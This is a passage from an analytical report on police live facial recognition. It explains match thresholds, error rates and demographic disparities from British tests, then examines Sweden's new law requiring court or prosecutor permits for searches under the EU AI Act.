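The face must also be large enough in the picture. According to OSAC, current systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes. Adults' eyes are about 64 millimetres apart, so a two-megapixel camera that puts 80 pixels between them covers a strip only about one and a half metres wide. A camera that covers a whole square will show most faces too small to compare.

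Camera angle and lighting also affect accuracy. OSAC advises mounting cameras about two metres above the ground, much lower than most older surveillance cameras. The best recent algorithms recognise faces at an angle fairly well, but strong sunlight can still leave half a face in shadow. Police using ordinary street cameras should therefore expect to miss more people than police using a parked van with cameras at a suitable height.

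The software uses a neural network to compute a face template from each usable face, which is the list of numbers it will compare. Its developers train the network on large numbers of photographs until pictures of the same person give similar numbers and pictures of different people give different ones. Blur, shadow and angle also change the numbers, so two pictures of one person rarely give the same template. A bad image may also lose the details that distinguish two people. Grother, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked in a set of slides whether low image quality causes false matches.

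The software computes a similarity score between the template from the street and the one from the reference photo. If the score is above the match threshold, the system sends an alert. Each manufacturer has its own scale, so a threshold that suits one product can be wrong for another. Essex Police, a force east of London, said it would set its threshold "at 0.6 or above" to keep false alerts balanced across demographic groups. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that the figure came from a test of another company's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

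An operator then compares the two faces side by side. If they look alike, a nearby officer may stop the person and ask for identification to check the match. This human check is the main protection against a false match, but people are not very good at comparing strangers' faces. Policing Insight, a trade publication, cited two standard tests in which participants judged whether two pictures showed the same person. Error rates reached 32.5% in one and 34% in the other. Trained operators may do better, but their task is harder because the software has already picked out someone who resembles the wanted person.

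British police inspectors found other weaknesses in November 2026. Some investigators did not know that a facial recognition result is only a lead, and some acted on possible matches without making enough further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The inspectors examined retrospective identification, which gives officers time to check a match. In a live search, officers may have less than a minute before the person is out of reach.

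A wrong match can lead police to stop an innocent person. In London, police stopped Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime volunteer, after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a wanted man. They held him for about 30 minutes, according to SE Londoner's *Live facial recognition*.

### The threshold and the two kinds of error

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly reports as a match. The missed-match rate is how often the system gives no correct alert when the wanted person passes the camera.

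Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate because fewer strangers score high enough to reach it. But the system also misses the wanted person more often, for instance when the light is poor or he is looking away. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effects. Only better software or better pictures can reduce both errors at once.

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, measured this trade-off in its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). Researchers took video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. The pedestrians filmed included 401 volunteers, who had each walked past the cameras about ten times. The researchers ran the video through the software that Essex Police uses and compared the volunteers' faces with a list of about 180,000 custody photographs. To measure misses, they added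 the volunteers' own pictures to the list.

| Match threshold | Volunteers recognised | Volunteers missed | False alerts per passer-by, 18,000 photos | False alerts per passer-by, 1,800 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 6.2% | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 8.3% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 10.7% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 13.3% | 1 in 20,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 |
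| 63 | 83.1% | 16.9% | Below 1 in 20,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 roughly doubles the misses but cuts false alerts by a factor of more than 20. The last two columns are estimates that the researchers scaled down from the full list, assuming that a list one tenth as long gives one tenth as many false alerts. Because they counted false alerts per passer-by rather than per comparison, the figures depend on the length of the list, unlike the false match rate.

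Essex Police asked Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, where on this scale to set the threshold. He advised against going below 50 without an exceptional need, and against going above 55 because the system would then miss dangerous offenders. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains why the force chose 55. Lowering the threshold to 51 would have found another 1.7% of wanted people, but Taylor thought this was not necessarily worth the extra false alarms. Police looking for a kidnapped child might reasonably choose a lower threshold, since a few mistaken stops would matter less than missing the child.

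### How many false alerts to expect

The expected number of errors follows from a simple formula:

*expected false alerts = faces scanned × people sought × false match rate*

In an invented example, cameras in a city centre scan 200,000 faces a day, the police seek one person, and the false match rate is 1 in 100,000. The system would produce 2 false alerts a day on average, or 60 in 30 days. At a rate of 1 in a million, it would produce an average of 6 in 30 days.

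With a watchlist of 1,000 people, the system compares each passer-by with 1,000 faces instead of one. The same cameras then produce about 2,000 false alerts a day at the worse rate and 200 at the better one. No police force could follow up 2,000 a day, so a force with a long list needs a much lower false match rate than one looking for a single person.

How far an officer should trust an alert also depends on how often the wanted person comes by. Suppose he passes a camera once in the 30 days and the system recognises him nine times out of ten, so the expected number of correct alerts is 0.9. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, there are also 60 false alerts, so the chance that a given alert is right is 0.9 out of 60.9, or about 1.5%. At 1 in a million, it is 13%. If he passes every day, the chance rises to 31% at the higher false match rate and 82% at the lower one.

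The length of the list doesn't affect the chance that an alert is correct, provided everyone on it is equally likely to turn up. If each person passes once, a list of 1,000 people gives 1,000 times as many false alerts and correct alerts as a list of one. Good intelligence about where a person will be makes the alerts more reliable. If the police are wrong and the person is in another city, every alert for that person will be false.

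The example assumes higher error rates than are typical of current software. At threshold 55, the National Physical Laboratory recorded seven false alerts in about 4,000 passages, comparing each passing face with 180,000 photographs. That is about one false match in 100 million comparisons. At that rate, the one-person search in the example would produce a false alert about once in 500 days. Even if the man came by only once a month, about 94% of alerts would be correct.

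That estimate is uncertain because all seven alerts came from three volunteers. It is also an average over pairs of people who mostly look different, such as a young woman and an old man, and the software easily tells them apart. Errors are concentrated among people who resemble the person in the photo. A neighbour with a similar face may set off the system every morning on the way to work, and an identical twin almost certainly will. Grother estimated that identical twins make up about 0.7% of the US population.

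### Laboratory tests and field tests

NIST runs the best-known laboratory tests of face recognition. Policing Insight described a leaderboard, apparently NIST's, on which the top 16 algorithms all missed fewer than 1% of the people they should have found when false positives were held to 0.3% of searches. No police force could use that setting in the street, because scanning 200,000 passers-by a day would produce 600 false alerts. The setting suits a search in which an investigator submits one picture and examines the results.

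The College of Policing, which writes guidance for British police forces, calls NIST's tests a good starting point but wants forces to test their own software on realistic material. NIST's *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE)* tested recognition in video of people who were mostly unaware of the cameras, but that was in 2017 and the software has changed a great deal since.

The National Physical Laboratory's test was closer to real use because the video came from actual streets, but the conditions were favourable. The days were sunny, the organisers had told volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached, and the reference photos were taken the same day. At threshold 55, the recognition rate still varied from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus.

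The recognition rate was much lower in a field test in Essex. Researchers from the University of Cambridge had 188 actors walk past police vans in Chelmsford, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. At the same threshold of 55, the system recognised only 50.7% of the people it was supposed to find, Biometric Update reported, although false alerts were extremely rare. Software from the same supplier had found 89% in the laboratory's test, but the versions may have differed, because the supplier has told Essex Police that it has since improved the algorithm. Both studies also found that the surroundings affected the results.

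A Swedish court that reads "89% accurate" in a product sheet should therefore not assume that police will find nine out of ten wanted people. If the true figure on a given street is about half, one camera would miss about half of the wanted people who pass it. Three cameras in a row would miss only about 12% if their errors were independent, but all three would use the same reference photo, and a bad photo would make each camera more likely to miss the person.

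### What police forces have recorded

Police figures come from real crowds and watchlists. POST gives the London police's alerts and arrests for 2024–25, and BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* gives the number of faces. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026) provide the numbers for Western Australia. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* covers Essex after its pause. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) covers a trial by the British Transport Police, which polices the railways.

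| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 962 |
| Western Australia, five months to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 122 |
| Essex, 22 deployments after the pause | 353,000 | 173 | 0 | 57 |
| London railway stations, to June 2026 | Over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The forces have very few false alerts for the number of faces they scan, but a rate per face is of little use to someone the police have just stopped. Police in Western Australia put their error rate at 0.00065%, or nine false alerts from 1.38 million faces. Those nine were 3.08% of the 292 alerts. Civil Liberties Australia disputed the police's method, and the police commissioner confirmed that each false alert had led to an interaction with the person.

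The railway trial is the clearest real example of the arithmetic above. It produced about one false alert per 300,000 faces, roughly the same rate as in London, where 99.5% of alerts were correct. But the system at the stations recognised nobody on the list, so its only alert was wrong. Carter (2026), in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*, reported that by the end of the trial in September the force had scanned more than half a million faces and made no arrests.

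Laboratory tests sometimes find higher error rates than police record in use. The National Physical Laboratory's 2023 test of the software used in London found 1 false match per 6,000 passers-by with a list of 10,000 photographs and a threshold of 0.6, according to Computer Weekly. If the London police had used a list of that length, three million faces should have produced around 500 false alerts, but the force recorded ten. Newer software may explain part of the gap, and so may the way officers record doubtful alerts, since the police seldom have independent proof of who a person was. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) has a column for alerts that officers judged to be true but did not confirm.

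Police figures also leave out wanted people who walked past without an alert, because nobody knows how many there were. A force can measure its missed-match rate only by sending volunteers past the cameras. Sussex Police called its system "100 percent" accurate after 61 correct alerts from 180,000 faces, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. A system that missed half the people on the list could produce the same result. A sample of 180,000 faces is also too small to rule out a false alert rate of about 1 in 60,000.

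### Arrests and crime

An arrest shows that the police found somebody they wanted, but not that they would otherwise have failed to find him or that his arrest prevented a crime. The London police reported 962 arrests from 2,067 correct alerts, so more than half did not end in an arrest. Some people are on British lists for reasons other than arrest, such as court conditions that officers want to check. According to the Greater Manchester Police register, a search of 7,397 faces in Manchester on 5 January 2026 produced eight correct alerts, three arrests and five cases in which officers took no action.

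The strongest claim about crime levels comes from Croydon in south London, where police mounted cameras at fixed sites for six months from October 2025. They made more than 170 arrests, and crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same period a year earlier, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reported that the cameras scanned 470,000 people and gave one false alert.

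A comparison with the year before cannot separate the effect of the cameras from that of other changes. The police chose Croydon partly because its crime rate was high, and an unusually high crime rate often falls somewhat without any new measure. Crime may also have moved to nearby streets, or fallen in similar districts without cameras. A better test would compare Croydon with those districts over the same months.

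The British arrest totals are even less useful as a guide for Sweden. British police make hundreds of arrests because they look for thousands of people, many of them for offences that the Swedish Act does not cover. A search for one person can lead to at most one arrest, and its value depends on who that person is.

### Skin colour, sex and age

The errors do not fall evenly. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, these shares of passages set off a false alert, with the full list of 180,000 photographs:

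| Group | Threshold 40 | Threshold 45 | Threshold 50 | Threshold 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 10.24% | 5.02% | 2.67% | 0.83% |
| Black men | 3.14% | 1.76% | 0.59% | 0.20% |
| Asian women | 4.34% | 0.75% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian men | 2.00% | 0.67% | 0.44% | 0.22% |
| White women | 0.24% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| White men | 0.35% | 0.23% | 0% | 0% |

At threshold 40, Black women set off false alerts about 40 times as often as white women. The differences were statistically significant at thresholds of 50 and below. At 55 they were not, but there were only seven false alerts, too few to reveal a difference if there was one. At 61 and above, the test produced no false alerts.

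False alert rates also varied by age. At threshold 40, the rate was 5.54% for people aged 21 to 29, 1.21% for those aged 12 to 20 and 0.88% for the oldest group. The system recognised the youngest volunteers slightly less often than adults in their thirties, but the difference may be due to chance. The test used same-day photos, so it did not measure how recognition changes as people age. Children's faces change faster than adults' do, so the age of the reference photo will matter most when Swedish police search for a child.

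Missed matches followed a different pattern. At threshold 55 the system recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of white men. The laboratory did not find this difference statistically significant, but the Cambridge researchers found a similar difference that was. A Black man on a watchlist is then more likely to be caught than a white man on the same list. Police who rely on the software therefore treat the two men unequally, even though it makes fewer mistakes about the Black man.

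The laboratory called the software "equitable" at threshold 55, meaning that differences between groups were either not significant or too small to matter in practice, taking into account a British guideline of fewer than 1 false alert per 1,000 passers-by. With 1,800 photographs, it accepted even threshold 45, where the rate for Black women was about 40 times that for white people, because few people in any group would set off an alert. With 18,000 photographs, the rate for Black women would exceed the guideline at threshold 50, at about 1 false alert per 375 passages. Essex Police wrote that neither study had found evidence of disproportionate false identification. That is true at threshold 55, which the force uses, but not at 50.

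Retrospective systems have shown larger gaps. The laboratory tested the software that British police used to search their national database and found false positive rates of 5.5% for Black, 4.0% for Asian and 0.04% for white subjects, according to Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*. POST gives a rate of 9.9% for Black women at a threshold of 0.8. These figures come from a different product in a different use, so they do not describe live search, but they do show that police can use software with such a fault for a long time. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, complained that nobody had told it about the problem earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

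In the London figures, eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people. The police told the BBC that the sample was very small and that no demographic imbalance was statistically significant. Even in so small a sample, chance does not easily explain the result. Even if 40% of passers-by had been Black, at least eight of ten false alerts would concern Black people only about once in 80 times, assuming the alerts were independent of one another. The imbalance could come from the watchlist rather than the software, because if many of the people on it are Black, more Black passers-by will resemble someone on it.

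### Can the software be objective?

The Swedish government has said that AI can be wholly objective, but the software can have different error rates for different people, as the British tests found. It does apply the same calculation to every face, and grudges or fatigue do not affect it. An officer who scans a crowd by eye may be less consistent, and the tests of human face matching give no reason to prefer an officer to the software.

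The Swedish human rights organisation Civil Rights Defenders warned in its response to the memorandum, *Yttrande över betänkandet Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (2025), that facial recognition tends to be less accurate for women and for people with darker skin. It relied on a 2020 text by the American Civil Liberties Union, and the newer results support the warning only in part. False alerts did fall most heavily on Black women at low thresholds, but they nearly disappeared at high thresholds, and the live system recognised Black men best of all. OSAC went further and listed the claim that facial recognition is "inaccurate and biased" as a myth, because algorithms differ and some have settings at which tests find no significant difference.

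OSAC's point is a reason to test each product, but it does not make the government's statement correct. If a system treats groups about equally at one threshold and unequally at another, its fairness depends on the person who sets the threshold. People also choose the reference photo, the place and the suspect. In an urgent case they will be tempted to lower the threshold to avoid missing anyone, and the British test found the largest differences between groups at lower thresholds.

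A search for one person also concentrates the errors on people who look like that person. The laboratory's list had about 30,000 photographs of Black women. If the false matches of the Black women in the test were all with these photographs, the rate was about 1 in a million comparisons at threshold 50 and 1 in 300,000 at 40, far higher than the average of 1 in 100 million at 55. A search for a Black woman would expose other Black women to roughly those rates, and white men to almost no risk. If Swedish police mostly search for young men from a few neighbourhoods, other young men who look like them will trigger most of the false alerts, even if the software has equal error rates for every group.

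## How a search is authorised

Article 5(3) of the AI Act requires someone outside the police to decide whether each search is worth the risk of a software error. A judicial authority or an independent administrative authority must authorise the search in advance, after a reasoned request. It may do so only if objective evidence or clear indications satisfy it that the search is necessary and proportionate.

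The Act, as published in Svensk författningssamling, has courts and prosecutors authorise searches. The Swedish government decided against giving this task to either of the supervisory bodies, IMY and the Commission on Security and Integrity Protection.

### Who applies and who decides

Who authorises a search depends on its purpose. A court always decides on searches for suspects, on a prosecutor's application, and a prosecutor always decides on searches for convicted people, on an application from the police. For victims, missing persons and people about to commit a violent crime, it also depends on the stage of the case. Police looking for a suspected trafficking victim need only a prosecutor's permit before an investigation begins, but need a court's permit afterwards. The Police Authority wanted the prosecutor's permit to remain valid until the court had ruled. The government replied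 in its November 2025 draft that the AI Act requires authorisation for "each use", and that the police could continue under the rule on urgent searches.

The court is normally the district court for the area where the crime took place. It decides on paper, without a hearing. Courts and prosecutors must decide promptly, and the police may use a permit as soon as they have it.

The government expected roughly 500 applications a year at first and about 1,000 after a few years, most of them to courts. It estimated that 1,000 applications would cost the courts an extra 5.3 million kronor a year, or about 5,300 kronor per application. A thousand a year is nearly three a day, which is a lot for a method that the government said the police may not use routinely. Each search could still meet the legal tests, but judges will have to treat these cases as exceptional even though they see them every week.

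### Absolute necessity and proportionality

Every search must pass two tests. It must be absolutely necessary, and the reasons for it must outweigh the intrusion.

Necessity depends mainly on whether the police have a workable alternative. A court might accept within hours that ordinary methods are too slow for a murder suspect who has left home and switched off his phone. If a convicted man reports to a probation office every Tuesday, the police can wait for him there instead.

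The proportionality test compares the likely harm without the search with the search's consequences for everyone it affects. The government's draft lists the seriousness of the crime, any sentence, the type of recognition, the number of people affected and whether the target is a child as factors. The test also applies while the search is running. If a large demonstration gathers in front of the cameras, for example, the police may have to stop even though the search could still help them.

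Advokatsamfundet (2025), the Swedish Bar Association, objected that the proportionality rule covered only part of the EU test, which also requires that a measure be suitable for its aim and that no less intrusive measure would be enough. The government replied that the Act's fixed purposes and its requirement of absolute necessity cover the rest of the test. This is convincing for the Act as adopted, because a search is not absolutely necessary if it cannot work or if a less intrusive alternative would be enough. The memorandum that the Bar Association was commenting on gave less support for the government's answer, because it required "exceptional importance" rather than absolute necessity.

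JO, the Parliamentary Ombudsman, raised a similar question about a related proposal, finding it unclear how absolute necessity and proportionality fitted together. JO suggested stating in the legal text that proportionality is required in addition to necessity, not instead of it. The Act has no such sentence, but it puts the two tests in separate sections that each limit when the police may search, so a search that fails one test is not allowed, however clearly it passes the other.

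Civil Rights Defenders and the Green Party wanted clearer rules on how to weigh the interests. The government answered that it could not give detailed guidance for every situation and left the weighing to those who apply the law. The parliamentary Committee on Justice (Justitieutskottet) agreed. A few borderline examples would have helped a prosecutor on night duty more than a list of factors, even though no text could settle every case.

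### What a permit must contain

A permit must state whom it concerns, the purpose, when and where it applies, and the reasons for the decision. If the police do not know the person's name, the permit can refer to, for example, the suspect in a particular case. When the police want to enforce a sentence, the permit must identify the judgment.

IMY also wanted the permit to specify whether the police could search by face, voice or way of moving. The government thought the police could rarely know this in advance, for instance when they locate a suspect and then follow him. But the government also listed the type of recognition among the factors in the proportionality test. A court can hardly weigh that factor without knowing which type the police intend to use.

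The Act also does not require the permit to state the match threshold, although the threshold largely determines how many innocent people the system flags. According to the government's draft, the prosecutor should normally consult the police before applying, partly to find out whether the reference photo is usable. Eskilstuna District Court wanted a rule on what an application must contain, since a written procedure gives judges fewer chances to ask questions. The government thought such a rule unnecessary because applicants have an interest in giving the court what it needs. That is true of facts that support the application, but a prosecutor has less reason to volunteer that the photo is blurred or the threshold is low, so a careful judge will have to ask about both.

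A permit may cover no more time or area than is absolutely necessary, and may last at most one month from the day of the decision. The memorandum had required only that both be "necessary", but the government tightened the wording after IMY and the Commission on Security and Integrity Protection objected.

The police or prosecutor can apply for a new permit before the old one expires, and the Act does not limit how many times they can do this. Civil Rights Defenders feared this would lead to continuous monitoring. The government replied that each application leads to a new review, as with secret coercive measures. How much protection this gives depends on whether the reviewer asks for new reasons. A month of searching without a result suggests that the person is somewhere else, which should make searching the same area again harder to justify.

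### Can a permit cover the whole country?

The Act sets no maximum area for a search. In its draft, the government wrote that the police sometimes face an imminent threat without clear information about its time or place. It said that an application could then cover a longer period and a larger area, "perhaps even" the whole country, if that was proportionate in the particular case.

Westerlund wrote in the Green Party's motion, *med anledning av prop. 2025/26:150*, that the remark remained in the final bill, and called such open wording deeply problematic. The Justice Committee left the remark out of its summary of the bill and wrote only that the area would differ from case to case. The memorandum had gone further, stating that a decision must sometimes cover the whole country and continue until the police find the person. The Prosecution Authority (Åklagarmyndigheten) particularly welcomed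 that statement.

A nationwide permit is possible, but it should be very rare. The best case for one might be when someone has threatened to attack a school without saying which. Usually the police will know the suspect's likely target, home town or friends, so a search of the entire country is not absolutely necessary.

The error rate matters more as the search area grows. Suppose cameras around the country scan five million faces a day. At a false match rate of 1 in 100 million, a search for one person would give about one false alert every 20 days. At 1 in a million, it would give five a day, and each could send officers after the wrong person.

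### Starting without a permit

The police may start a search without a permit if waiting for one could defeat the purpose of the search. The Swedish term for this situation is *fara i dröjsmål* ("danger in delay"). The police must document the search and why they could not wait. A permit application must follow without unnecessary delay, and no later than 24 hours after the search starts. If the court or prosecutor refuses the application, the police must stop the search immediately and delete the data.

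The 24-hour limit applies only to filing the application. The Act requires a prompt decision but sets no fixed deadline for it, so a search without a permit can lawfully run for more than a day while a court considers the application.

The government gave examples of urgent situations: a serious crime has just happened, a violent prisoner has escaped, a wanted person is about to leave the country, or the police learn at short notice that a suspect will attend a meeting. The Swedish Union of Journalists and the newspaper publishers' association opposed the exception altogether. The Green Party accepted a narrow exception but warned that control might in practice shift from before the search to after it.

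That risk is greatest in searches for suspects, because Swedish courts do not offer immediate decisions around the clock. A search for a suspect at night will often begin without a permit. Prosecutors can usually decide quickly at any hour, so police trying to prevent a crime will find it harder to explain why they did not ask first.

Recital 35 of the AI Act describes an urgent case as one where it is objectively impossible in practice to get a permit before starting. The government considered the Swedish term equivalent, but added that the more important it is to find the person, the more room the police have to start without a permit. Under the recital, the police should still call a prosecutor first if one can be reached by phone, however dangerous the person is.

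The Commission on Security and Integrity Protection suggested that only certain officials be allowed to start an urgent search. The government pointed to the Police Ordinance, which already allows only specially qualified staff to make decisions that may restrict constitutional rights.

The draft is inconsistent on whether a prosecutor may order such a search. In the chapter on urgent use, the government agreed with the Swedish Prosecution Authority (Åklagarmyndigheten) that it would be alien to Swedish law for a prosecutor leading an investigation to direct the police to start a search. But in the commentary on the same provision, the government wrote that nothing prevents a prosecutor from doing so. The Act gives the police and the Security Service the power to start a search, which fits the chapter better than the commentary.

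### An example: a shooting in Malmö

The following case is invented. At 20.50 on Thursday 14 January 2027, someone shoots a man dead outside a restaurant in Malmö. By 22.00 two witnesses and a camera image point to a 20-year-old known to the police, and the prosecutor leading the investigation considers him reasonably suspected of murder. Officers find nobody at his flat, and his phone is off. At 22.10 a caller says the suspect is on his way to a train to Denmark.

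At 22.20 a police officer with the authority to decide starts a live search at three railway stations, using a recent custody photo. She records that the suspect may leave within minutes and that no court can rule in time. The search probably passes both tests. The police have tried the obvious alternatives, and officers on the platforms could easily miss one face in a crowd. The crime is among the most serious, and the search covers only places that fit the tip. On the other hand, the system will process the faces of many travellers who have nothing to do with the case.

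The deadline for the application is 22.20 on Friday, but the prosecutor should not wait that long. He sends it to Malmö District Court at 08.45 and asks for a permit covering the whole city for a month. At 13.00 the court grants one for the three stations until 22 January, because the police have no information that the person they are looking for is elsewhere in the city. The prosecutor may appeal against the court's refusal of the rest, and the police can continue searching at the stations in the meantime.

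On Monday 18 January, Danish police arrest the man in Copenhagen. The Swedish police must tell the prosecutor at once, and the prosecutor must revoke the permit immediately, even though it has four days left.

If the cameras had instead found the suspect at 22.35 on Thursday, the search would have ended before anyone had applied for a permit. The prosecutor would have reported the search to the court, which would have examined whether there had been grounds for it. The Act does not repeat the 24-hour limit for such a report, but prosecutors would do well to keep to it, since a quick arrest does not justify a slower review.

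Suppose instead nobody has been shot. At 22.10 on Thursday, a reliable informant tells the police that the same man intends to shoot a rival outside a certain gym on Saturday evening. The police have not opened an investigation.

| | After the shooting | Before a feared shooting |
|---|---|---|
| What the police need | Reasonable suspicion of murder | An imminent risk of a serious violent crime |
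| Who applies | The prosecutor leading the investigation | The police |
| Who decides | Malmö District Court | A prosecutor |
| Likely area | The three stations | The streets around the gym |
| Who may appeal | The prosecutor, against a full or partial refusal | Nobody |

With two days left and a prosecutor on call, the police have little reason to start without a permit. If the man carries out the shooting on Saturday and escapes, the police will open an investigation, and the preventive permit will no longer apply. They can keep searching under the urgent rule while the prosecutor applies to the court.

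The case is harder to classify if the informant adds that the man has already bought a pistol for the shooting, because he may then be guilty of preparing a murder, which is itself a crime. For this reason, Stockholm District Court warned of problems in drawing the line between prosecutors' cases and courts' cases. The government saw no problem, since a court decides as soon as there is an investigation. This rule is clear, but it means whoever decides when to open an investigation also determines who reviews the search.

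### Should one body decide everything?

None of those who commented on the memorandum opposed requiring a permit, but they disagreed about who should grant it. The Prosecution Authority wanted prosecutors to decide every case, and the Police Authority agreed. The Bar Association, the Institute for Human Rights (a state body), the Centre for Justice and Civil Rights Defenders wanted the courts to decide every case, and the Green Party later took the same position in parliament.

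Like the government, the Swedish Prosecution Authority (Åklagarmyndigheten) argued that the technology gives the police no new information. It wrote that the only effect on everyone except the target is that the technology rules them out as "not person X". It also argued that a divided authorisation system causes delays, because the same events may need a new decision when a case enters a new stage.

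The argument about time has some force, as the Malmö case shows. The description of bystanders is too optimistic because it ignores people the system mistakes for person X. Åklagarmyndigheten also wrote that the truly sensitive use would be following somebody over time, which it thought the proposed law did not allow. But the government wrote in its later draft that locating a person includes following them to see where they go. By Åklagarmyndigheten's own reasoning, that makes the method more sensitive than the authority assumed.

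The government kept permit decisions for investigations with the courts because a prosecutor usually leads the investigation and would otherwise both apply for the permit and grant it. It gave prosecutors the decisions for prevention, reasoning that they can act quickly and that courts are unused to police intelligence work. It also gave prosecutors the decisions for enforcing sentences, which the memorandum had assigned to the courts.

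The point about speed is sound, but the one about unfamiliarity is weaker, because Swedish courts already decide on secret coercive measures to prevent serious crimes. The government acknowledged this but said those measures are not comparable with a face search. That may be a reason for less strict review, but it does not show that judges could not understand the material.

Under existing Swedish law, a court authorises secret measures to find people who evade custodial sentences, but in urgent cases a prosecutor may do so until the court has ruled. The same arrangement for face searches would have allowed a quick decision at night, with a judge's review afterwards.

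### Does a prosecutor meet the EU requirement?

The AI Act does not define "judicial authority". The government cited case C-817/19, an EU Court of Justice ruling on air passenger data, for the principle that such an authority must be independent and impartial. It argued that Swedish prosecutors qualify because they act independently of the executive, must consider evidence for and against a person, and make their own decisions within the agency. Sweden has also named them as judicial authorities for European arrest warrants and investigation orders.

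*Prokuratuur* (C-746/18), decided by the same court in March 2021, is a harder test. It concerned an Estonian woman convicted of theft and other offences, partly on telephone data that investigators had obtained with a prosecutor's permission. The EU court held that a public prosecutor's office that directs investigations and brings prosecutions may not authorise access to such data, even if it has a duty to be objective and to look for evidence on both sides. Whoever reviews the request must be a third party in relation to the authority that makes it, and must have no part in the investigation.

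The ruling interpreted a directive on electronic communications, so it does not directly decide what the AI Act means. The AI Act also uses the term "judicial authority", which can cover more than courts. But both rules require an independent review before the police use a method that affects people's privacy, and the EU court might well apply similar standards.

Searches in criminal investigations are safe from legal challenge on this point because a court authorises them. Åklagarmyndigheten's proposal would have been much more open to challenge. The agency argued that a prosecutor who leads an investigation is as capable as a court of finding that the law does not permit a measure, which is close to the argument that failed in *Prokuratuur*.

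It is less certain whether a prosecutor counts as a third party in preventive searches. Prosecutors do not run the police's intelligence work, and Åklagarmyndigheten can assign these decisions to prosecutors who do not lead investigations. An individual prosecutor can then be a third party. But the ruling refers to the prosecutor's office, and Åklagarmyndigheten will also bring the charges if the feared crime takes place. The conflict of roles is smaller in enforcement cases because the investigation is over and another agency carries out the sentence.

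According to the government's draft, the Chancellor of Justice (Justitiekanslern) was unsure whether EU law allows prosecutors to authorise searches, and the Centre for Justice doubted that prosecutors were independent enough of police intelligence work. The draft's chapter on permits includes these doubts but does not mention *Prokuratuur*. The government relied instead on its earlier conclusion that prosecutors may authorise the police to collect electronic communications data for intelligence purposes.

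Prosecutors probably meet the requirement in Article 5(3) when they have no role in the case, but only the EU court can settle the question. It might do so if a preventive search leads to a prosecution and the defence challenges the permit. If the court rejected the Swedish arrangement, searches that relied on prosecutors' permits would fall under the EU ban.

### No public representative

In cases about hidden cameras or microphones, a Swedish court appoints a public representative, who can oppose the application and appeal if the court grants it. The Act excludes these representatives from face-search cases, so the judge receives the prosecutor's application but no opposing argument.

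The Swedish Bar Association (Advokatsamfundet) warned that excluding a privacy representative could conflict with the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU Charter. It argued that IMY, the privacy regulator, can supervise the system but cannot speak in every case, and that even the court that authorises signals intelligence hears a privacy representative, although national security is at stake there. The memorandum had justified the exclusion by the need for speed, but the Bar Association replied that requests to use hidden cameras can be just as urgent.

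In its draft, the government also argued that a face search is comparable to secret monitoring of electronic communications, which gives the police data about calls and messages but not their content. Courts do not appoint a representative in those cases either. The government thought a representative is most useful when the intrusion can vary greatly, for example with the place or angle of a hidden camera. It added that qualified representatives are hard to recruit and that an inquiry was already reviewing the system. Justitieutskottet accepted the main arguments.

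The government's reasoning about variation supports having a representative. A face search can cover one station for an evening or, by the government's account, perhaps the whole country for a month. A representative could argue about the area and length of the search, and could ask about the photo and the threshold. The need for speed is not a strong objection, because the police can start urgent searches without a permit and the court could hear a representative the next day.

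The shortage of lawyers is a more serious problem if there are 1,000 applications a year. Parliament could have limited the requirement to searches over large areas or long periods, where the public has most at stake.

### Who can appeal

Nobody can appeal against a permit issued by a prosecutor. When a court decides on the permit, the prosecutor can appeal against a full or partial refusal, but neither the person the police are looking for nor anyone else who passes the cameras can appeal against an approval.

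Civil Rights Defenders called this a considerable flaw and wanted both sides to have a right of appeal. The Bar Association wanted a right to appeal prosecutors' decisions. The government answered that the AI Act does not require appeals, that prosecutors' decisions cannot normally be appealed in Sweden, and that an independent body examines the case before the search begins. The Justice Committee repeated these points.

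The person being searched for could seldom stop a search by appealing, because telling him about it in advance would defeat its purpose. An appeal could still get him a ruling afterwards on whether the search was lawful. A public representative could appeal while the search was under way, so excluding representatives also removes the most practical way to challenge a permit.

The government defended the prosecutor's right of appeal partly on the grounds that it would let case law develop, which it considered especially important for a new technology. But higher courts will see only cases in which a district court has refused something. They can set some limits by confirming that a refusal was right, but they will not hear cases in which a district court allowed too much. Permits issued by prosecutors themselves will produce no case law, even though they include permits for preventive searches,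 which the government thought might cover the whole country.

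## Notification, deletion and supervision

Nobody can appeal against an approved search, so mistakes have to be discovered in other ways. The police must assess the system's risks before first using it, report every search to IMY and delete some of the data. Prosecutors must notify some of the people the police find.

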